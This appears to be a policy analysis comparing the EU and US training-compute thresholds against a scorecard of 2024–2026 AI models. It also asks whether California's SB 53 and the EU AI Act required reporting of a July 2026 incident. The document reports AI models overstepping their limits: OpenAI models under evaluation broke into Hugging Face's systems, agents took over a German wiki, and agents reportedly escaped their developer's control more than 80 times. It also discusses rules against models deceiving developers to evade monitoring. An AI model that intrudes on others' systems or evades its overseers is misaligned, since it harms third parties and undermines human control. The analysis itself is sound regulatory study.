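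A student model normally comes after its teacher, so if the teacher was above the line, regulators had a chance to examine the ability there first. A dangerous student below the line would therefore be a weaker objection to a line meant as an early warning than to one meant to catch every model with a known dangerous ability.

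## Which models of 2024 to 2026 stood above and below each line

Fourteen models give a fair idea of how well the two lines worked. They include some of the largest models of the period, those that most worried their developers or a government, and a few that were unusually strong for their size. The comparison treats 10^25 and 10^26 as if both had applied throughout, although no American law used 10^26 for most of 2025. It therefore tests the thresholds themselves rather than the laws that used them.

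### Where the compute figures come from

Meta and DeepSeek published enough for anyone to calculate the totals for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1. Most developers publish nothing, so the best figures come from Epoch AI, which works from a developer's hardware where it can. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the range is

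Low: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

High: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10^26 operations in its current data. Even the low figure is above the US line of 10^26, though it would fall below the line, to about 9 × 10^25, if the chips ran at 30 percent of full speed.

When the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known totals, then reads off the compute that the new model's scores imply. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A model estimated at 5 × 10^25 would still be above the EU line if the true figure were 2.2 times lower, and would be above the US line as well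 if it were 2.2 times higher.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI used GPT-4.5's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US line. The current figure is six times as high, which puts the model above the line. Estimates based on scores also assume that compute predicts scores, so they are poor evidence that it does.

Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models, because inference-time compute raises their scores. As a result, its current data have no compute figure for o1 or for any Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a note that Willison reproduces, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

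Only guesses are available for the training compute of the strongest Claude models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total chip supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes him, notes that this roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute for a large model, but found no reliable estimate to check it against. Vladimir Nesov's working figure for Fable 5, in the discussion under backslashN's post, is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The two guesses differ by a factor of about three and may not describe exactly the same model, but both are above 10^26 FLOP.

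### The scorecard

"Probably" marks a placement that depends on a guess or a speculative estimate.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | EU line | US line | Danger indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's figures | Above | Below | None |
| o1, December 2024 | 1 to 6 × 10^25 | Inferred from Epoch AI | Above | Below | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.5 to 3.9 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's figures | Below | Below | None |
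| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above | Above | None |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above | Above | None |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Above | Unclear | High-risk safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Undisclosed, perhaps 1 to 6 × 10^25 | Guess from o3 | Probably above | Probably below | High-risk safeguards |
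| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, speculative | Above | Probably below | High-risk safeguards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Undisclosed | None | Unclear | Probably below | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Undisclosed, perhaps 7.5 × 10^25 | Nesov's guess | Above | Probably below | High-risk safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Undisclosed, perhaps 10^27 | Greenblatt's guess | Above | Probably above | Restricted release |
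| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | Just below | Below | None |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Undisclosed, perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess | Above | Probably above | High-risk safeguards, government restriction |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Undisclosed | None | Unclear | Probably below | None |

The range for o1 comes from two of Epoch AI's judgements. Epoch thinks OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, which would put o1 above the EU line. It also says that most leading models since GPT-4, including o1's successor o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, a limit of about 6 × 10^25. OpenAI has not said which model it built ChatGPT agent on, but if that model was close to o3, the same range applies.

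Haiku 4.5 almost certainly falls below 10^26, since Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models and even the mid-sized 3.7 Sonnet was below that line. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the closest available evidence is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10^24. Moonshot would have had to raise its training compute 17-fold in nine months to reach the US line, but less than twofold to reach the EU line.

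### The first biological safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of protections it had never used before. Its safety policy reserves them for models that might substantially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In a trial described in the model's system card, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, with margins of error of 13 points. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but could no longer rule it out.

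OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. It treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 three weeks later.

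All three models were probably above the EU line. The US line did much worse, because OpenAI's largest known model, GPT-4.5, needed none of these safeguards in February, while two others that probably used less compute needed them by August. Grok 3 met no indicator either, but that is weaker evidence about the model because xAI had only a draft safety framework when it released Grok 3.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new reasoning methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

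Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. If so, 2025 was an unusually bad year for applying the US threshold to OpenAI's models. But a regulator relying on that threshold of 10^26 operations would still have looked at GPT-4.5 and ignored GPT-5.

For biological risk, the claim that new dangers appear first in models above the line holds at 10^25. At the US line of 10^26, it depends entirely on Opus 4, the first model to get safeguards against that risk, and Epoch AI's estimate of Opus 4's training compute ranges from half that line to twice it.

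### Mythos and the hacking evidence

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and could chain several flaws into one attack.

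The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Those rates amount to 2.8-fold and almost 6-fold growth a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of even the faster trend.

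People who work in computer security were often less alarmed. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May, a month after the release, that the early fears looked exaggerated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described outside testing that suggested a version of GPT-5.5 made for security work was just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing attacks. Epoch AI's review of 11 June acknowledged that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, but still put Mythos Preview well ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, where its advantage was clearest.

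Mythos Preview stays on the list of dangerous models because Anthropic restricted it, whatever the sceptics thought. But the indicators depend heavily on developers' choices. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so a model of similar strength can meet one fewer indicator because its developer was less cautious or less eager to publicise its caution.

Two days before Epoch AI's review, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, almost certainly these two. They were unavailable until 1 July. This is the clearest case of a government restricting a model in this period, although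 it is evidence only of what officials feared the models might do.

Mythos may have been above the US line. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its jump in capability, which would fit Greenblatt's guess. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable advance in hacking in February. If Mythos was above the line and Nesov is right that Opus 4.6 took less than 10^26 FLOP, the line covered Mythos, which frightened governments, but not Opus 4.6, which should have warned them earlier.

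### How many dangerous models each line caught

Six of the fourteen models meet at least one indicator: Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5. This count excludes the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Because so many training-compute totals are secret, each line needs a best case and a worst case.

In the best case for the EU line, ChatGPT agent is above it, and Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are below it. In the worst case, the agent is below it and the other two are above it. The agent could be below the line if, for instance, OpenAI built it on a model as small as o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In the best case for the US line, Opus 4, GPT-5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are all above it, and in the worst case all five are below it. GPT-5 could be above the US line because Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute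 is speculative, and the line is about 1.5 times that estimate.

| Line and case | Dangerous models caught | Covered models that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| EU, best case | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| EU, worst case | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| US, best case | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| US, if the outside guesses are right | 2 or 3 of 6 (33% or 50%) | 2 of 4 or 3 of 5 (50% or 60%) |
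| US, worst case | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

Based on outside guesses of training compute, the US line's result depends on whether Opus 4 falls above or below it. The EU line looks good at catching dangerous models either way, and secrecy about compute hardly affects that result. But because of that secrecy, nobody outside the companies can say whether the US line did nearly as well or failed completely.

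These shares are rough because, with only six models, each one changes a share by 17 percentage points. The shares also depend on whether a developer's similar releases are counted separately. Anthropic also released Opus 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8, presumably with the same safeguards as Opus 4.6. Nesov guesses that all three are below 10^26. If so, counting them separately would reduce the US line's share from 2 in 6 to 2 in 9, or 22 percent, without adding evidence about how the line works.

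The share of covered models that were dangerous depends even more on the choice of models, because this list deliberately includes famous dangerous ones. A fuller count gives a very different share for the EU line. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, including video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and large language models little known outside the industry, such as Aramco's Metabrain. As far as is publicly known, only one of the 33 (3 percent), Claude Opus 4, had by then received high-risk safeguards, a restricted release for safety, or a government restriction aimed at its abilities. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below the line but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

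The four models in the scorecard that were released before May 2025 and exceeded the EU line of 10^25 FLOP met no indicator. Of those released from May 2025 on, all six that were probably above the line met at least one. For its first two years, the line mostly covered models that proved harmless, which supports the complaint that it was too low. By 2026 it covered models that their own developers considered risky. The scorecard exaggerates this change because it omits Google's models and the large but unremarkable models of 2026, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

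Too few models are known to exceed the US line for a fuller count to help. The obvious addition is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. xAI gave it filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4 is a hit if those filters count as safeguards reserved for high-risk models, and a false alarm otherwise. It is hard to tell which, because xAI's rules don't divide models into levels as clearly as Anthropic's or OpenAI's do.

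### The placements that decide the result

McCandlish's disclosure narrows down which Anthropic models exceeded 10^26 but doesn't settle it. Anthropic released at least seven Claude models in the first half of 2026: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His "most" would be true of these seven if only the last three exceeded 10^26, or if all seven were below it. His statement also covers later models, such as Opus 5.5, which Nesov thinks is probably above the line.

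McCandlish also said that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. Based on public scores, only Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 plausibly reached it, among the scored models released by June. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 when it came out in February, compared with 154.7 for the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on the same day. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 each scored below an OpenAI model that was already on sale. Fable 5 scored 161.0, practically tied with GPT-5.5 Pro.

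If McCandlish had general ability in mind, at least one of those two models may well be below 10^26, and both had high-risk safeguards. The US line would then have failed to cover a frontier model, which is a much more serious failure than missing a small model that has caught up. But he may have been thinking of coding, or of a model released after June. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the training compute of each model.

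McCandlish's statement doesn't apply to Opus 4, which came out in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for it was 1.5 × 10^26, based partly on reasoning that Opus 4 must be larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable with GPT-4.5. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series is about half that. Epoch AI's current data give no figure, which is probably the most sensible position.

### A stricter and a looser definition of danger

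Four of the six dangerous models are on the list only because their developers switched on safeguards, which in several cases they did because they couldn't rule out a danger. Under a stricter definition that required a developer or a government to have kept the model from the public, only Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would qualify.

A looser definition would count weaker versions of the same indicators, which adds four models:

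- DeepSeek-R1, because several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, mainly over users' data.
- Grok 3, which was probably the model behind the antisemitic posts that Grok made on X in July 2025, when a Turkish court also blocked some of its output.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders in July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing or use, as Fortune reported in October. The site marked the tip as spam.
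- Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse.

| Definition | EU: dangerous models caught | EU: covered models that were dangerous | US: dangerous models caught | US: covered models that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 2 of 2 (100%) | 17 to 22% | 0 to 2 of 2 (0 to 100%) | 0 to 50% |
| Four indicators | 5 or 6 of 6 (83 to 100%) | 45 to 60% | 0 to 5 of 6 (0 to 83%) | 0 to 71% |
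| Looser | 6 to 9 of 10 (60 to 90%) | 67 to 75% | 1 to 6 of 10 (10 to 60%) | 50 to 86% |

The stricter definition is the best one for the US line's defenders. If Greenblatt and Nesov are right, the 10^26 line covered both models that anyone kept from the public, and half of the models it covered were dangerous, compared with about a fifth for the EU line. If they are wrong, it covered neither, so the case for the US line on this definition depends on two undisclosed compute totals.

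Under the looser definition, the EU line also starts to miss dangerous models. It certainly misses R1, though R1 meets that definition on grounds of privacy rather than ability.

A still stricter test would count a model as dangerous only if it had caused a catastrophe on SB 53's scale. No model in the table is known to have done so. By that test, the table would contain no dangerous models, and every model covered by either line would be a false alarm.

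### Strong models that nobody flagged

Under all of these definitions, the EU line's high score may partly reflect how much developers disclose. All six dangerous models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have detailed safety policies and publish what they do under them. Most of the strong models below 10^25 come from Chinese developers that publish much less.

In general ability, several of those models have overtaken the ones that first needed biological safeguards. The figures below are Epoch AI's.

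| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | 143.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 model outperformed Opus 4 two months after Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed special protection. Anyone can download Qwen3, and its training compute was half the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also free to download, performs as well as GPT-5.

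A general score is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology or hacking, and the index's margins of error are several points wide. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released for free download in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 140.6. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy fell short of its High level. So a model can come fairly close to Opus 4 on general tests without needing the same safeguards, at least by OpenAI's standards. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b.

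Kimi K3.1 Pro gives more direct cause for concern. The Next Web reported that removing the cyberattack material cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Moonshot then released the model's parameters on 4 November 2026, so users can try to train the missing skills back in. If a company with a formal high-risk level had made a model with that record, the model might well have counted as dangerous.

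If DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro belong on the list, the EU line caught between 5 and 7 of 8 dangerous models, or 63 to 88 percent, and its apparently perfect record partly reflects which developers publish safety reports. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3 percent below the threshold. That gap is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as Meta used to train a small Llama model in 2023. The estimate's uncertainty is larger than the gap, and the estimate may leave out synthetic data that the EU's rules include.

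## Whether the laws covered the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had done it, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited.

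The Hugging Face intrusion is a documented serious incident, so the models behind it count as dangerous. OpenAI hasn't published their training compute. The models were very probably above the EU threshold, since Epoch AI's estimate for the older GPT-5 is more than six times that threshold. They could be on either side of the US threshold. Adding them to the scorecard as a seventh dangerous case would bring the total above the EU threshold to 6 or 7 of 7, and the total above the US threshold to between 0 and 6.

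The incident is more useful as a test of the laws that use those thresholds. A compute threshold determines which models and developers a law covers, but whether a developer has to report an incident depends on the law's other provisions.

### Three possible reasons in California

California officials said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September. The word "threshold" is ambiguous here, because SB 53 has a compute threshold for models and a separate test of how bad an incident must be. The intrusion could have fallen outside the reporting rule for any of three reasons:

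- the models took less than 10^26 operations to train;
- the intrusion was not a "critical safety incident" as the law defines one;
- OpenAI had not released the models.

The definition is enough to explain the result. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
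2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third. The second requires harm on the law's catastrophic scale, and the intrusion was far too small to qualify. It was otherwise the right kind of event, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

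Only the fourth kind could arguably apply. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one this capable. His point is a reasonable argument that the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. But the state would also have had to conclude that the models deceived OpenAI, and it evidently didn't think the incident met all the conditions.

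Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI told Booth that with a bar this high, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

The models' unreleased status is a weaker explanation for why the intrusion went unreported under SB 53. The law covers a frontier developer from the start of training, and none of its four kinds of incident requires customers to have access to the model. Large developers' duty to report risks from internal use also covers unreleased models. Release matters mainly for other duties. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that SB 53's main disclosure duties begin at deployment and that the law covers earlier stages only indirectly. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on these models before testing them.

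### Whether the compute line excluded the models

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the compute threshold in his statement of 4 December. He could be right, because all four kinds of incident covered by California's reporting duty must involve a frontier model. If OpenAI's models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the duty could not have applied to them, however much damage they did.

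But McCandlish works for a competitor that is campaigning for a lower threshold, and OpenAI has not disclosed the figure that would confirm his claim. There is also some evidence against it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches within days, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law. A strict definition of harm would exclude all of them, whereas the compute threshold would do so only if all three companies' models were below 10^26. That is possible, since McCandlish says most of Anthropic's are.

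OpenAI as a company is probably covered. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI became a frontier developer when it trained that model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also treats the company as covered. It argued in September that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint concerns different models, so it doesn't show how much compute the models in the Hugging Face incident used.

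### What the state did next

On 18 September Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), he asked for recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. These measures concern what developers must do and report, and none would change the compute threshold that defines a frontier model.

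The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The accompanying announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists recommendations to expand incident reporting and to require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. These would address the second and third possible reasons for the gap. The listed recommendations do not mention the 10^26 threshold, but they include baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Read literally, that would make the threshold irrelevant to those standards, though a press release is a poor guide to how a bill would define an AI company.

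The state's own statements therefore suggest that the main problem is the definition of an incident, followed by the stage of development. They don't establish whether the models exceeded the 10^26 threshold, which is covered by the Department of Technology's separate annual review.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on breaches of other statutes.

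The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the Attorney General details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the figure of 80 is right, the state had to use subpoenas to learn about events that its incident law apparently didn't require anyone to report.

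*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The legal steps in the EU

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require the same for future ones. The Act sets four conditions for when an incident must be reported.

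**The developer must provide a model with systemic risk**, because Article 55 places the reporting duty on those providers. This is the easiest condition to meet, since OpenAI has sold models above the EU's compute threshold for years.

**The duty must cover a model that is still in testing**, which is the hardest condition to meet. As 虎嗅网 explains, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a provider also depends on putting a model on the market. A model that never leaves the laboratory may therefore be outside the rules, however much compute was used to train it.

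However, there is a good argument that the intrusion was reportable. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model after the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. An experimental version of a model already on sale would then be covered, while a model from a new pretraining run that OpenAI never intended to sell might not be. The Attorney General's complaint calls the models "experimental versions of OpenAI's AI models", which could describe either. A very similar intrusion next year could escape the rule if it involved a model of the second kind.

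**The event must be a serious incident.** DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hack that hurt nobody would most plausibly qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rules if it exposed personal data.

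The definition is vague, but it doesn't require anything like 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, so its drafters clearly thought a hack could be a serious incident.

The provider must report without undue delay and cover possible corrective measures in the report. This duty already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

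Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The code strengthens Herbosch's conclusion because its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, not only after release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the code is voluntary, so it can't settle what the Act requires of a developer that hasn't signed the code.

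The AI Office has acted while lawyers still disagree. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how much depends on the developer's reading of the rules. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition. The company filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. All three incidents involved the same company and the same law, so the compute threshold can't explain why they were treated differently.

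Hennis also points out that the code asks developers to consider near misses, a category the Act does not include. A near miss can lead a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, even when the developer doesn't have to file an incident report.

### Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stricter of the two, instead of vetoing it in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the governor's September order as a revival of parts of that bill, which lends Wiener's view some support.

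Wiener's claim doesn't hold for the compute threshold, because SB 1047 and SB 53 both set it at 10^26 operations. If OpenAI's models used too little training compute to meet SB 53's threshold, they also fell short of SB 1047's.

He has a strong case on incident reporting if the models were above the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died or been injured. Such incidents included a covered model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion didn't demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but that would have been much harder than arguing that no critical harm had occurred.

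It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Moses lists the bill's main requirements as safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the ability to shut the model down would have been of little use until then. An audit might have found the weak monitoring if the auditors had looked at test systems as well as products.

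### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. In Constantin's account, the company wanted the law to:

- cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents;
- define those incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information;
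- strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

The second change would make the definition cover a case like Hugging Face, because it requires neither injuries nor a billion dollars in damage. But it would leave out incidents with no third party, such as the one in the complaint in which OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. The wiki takeover might not qualify either, unless it exposed something confidential.

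The amendments OpenAI requested would leave the compute threshold at 10^26 and cover only "frontier models". They would not apply to the models that prompted the request if those models were below the threshold. This is a modest reason to think the models were above it, because OpenAI is unlikely to have knowingly proposed amendments that did not cover its own models. But its policy staff may not have considered compute at all.

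### How much of the gap was due to compute

The effect of the compute threshold depends on whether the definition of an incident also changes. The table is based on the assumptions that the models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and that a wider definition would cover any unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems, whether or not the model was on the market.

| Change to SB 53 | Models above 10^26 | Models between 10^25 and 10^26 |
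|---|---|---|
| None | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Lower the line to 10^25 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Widen the definition | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Do both | Reportable | Reportable |

Lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough to cover the intrusion. If the models were above 10^26 operations, the gap was due entirely to the definition. If they were below, California would have had to both lower the threshold and widen the definition. McCandlish's example therefore supports a lower threshold only if the models were below 10^26, and only together with a wider definition.

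The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act also used 10^26 but defined an incident more broadly. Alex Bores, who sponsored it, said that it would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion and that, because of lobbying by OpenAI and others, the final version does not. He has an interest in defending his bill, and his claim assumes that the models were large enough to be covered. If he is right, New York lost its right to a report by narrowing the definition of an incident while leaving the compute figure unchanged.

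## Whether another trigger would have caught more of the dangerous models

A wider definition of an incident helps only if the law also covers the company or model involved. SB 53 and the AI Act decide coverage mainly by training compute, but lawmakers could have chosen a different trigger (the condition that brings a model or its developer under a law). The main alternatives are a lower compute threshold combined with a test of company size, a compute threshold that moves with the size of the largest training run, a rule for companies with large revenues or research budgets, a test of what a model can do, and official designation of individual models.

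*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares triggers by when the relevant figure becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning about triggers that outsiders cannot check. Companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and most stayed silent, so outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or ignoring it.

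| Trigger | Earliest use | Who holds the information | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 with a size test | Before training | The developer | Misses efficient models and small companies |
| Within tenfold of the largest run | Before training | The leading developers, mostly in secret | Rises whenever somebody trains a bigger model |
| Company revenue or spending | Before training | The company and its auditors | Misses new entrants |
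| Tested capability | Before release | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | Comes late and can understate ability |
| Official designation | Usually after release | Developers, users and outside experts | Somebody has to notice the model |

### A lower line with a size test

Anthropic's June proposal is of this kind. It combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of AI revenue or research spending. A developer can apply both tests before training, using its budget and its latest accounts.

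Because a developer has to meet both conditions, this rule can't catch any model that the plain 10^25 line misses. It produces fewer false alarms than the EU's rule and, unlike the US line, covers large developers' models between 10^25 and 10^26, where many of the 2026 Claude models probably fall.

As dangerous models get cheaper to train, both tests start to miss them at about the same time.

### A line that moves with the largest run

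Kumar and Manning also studied what they call frontier-connected thresholds. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, then covers any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. If M is the largest run so far, the line is

T = M / 10

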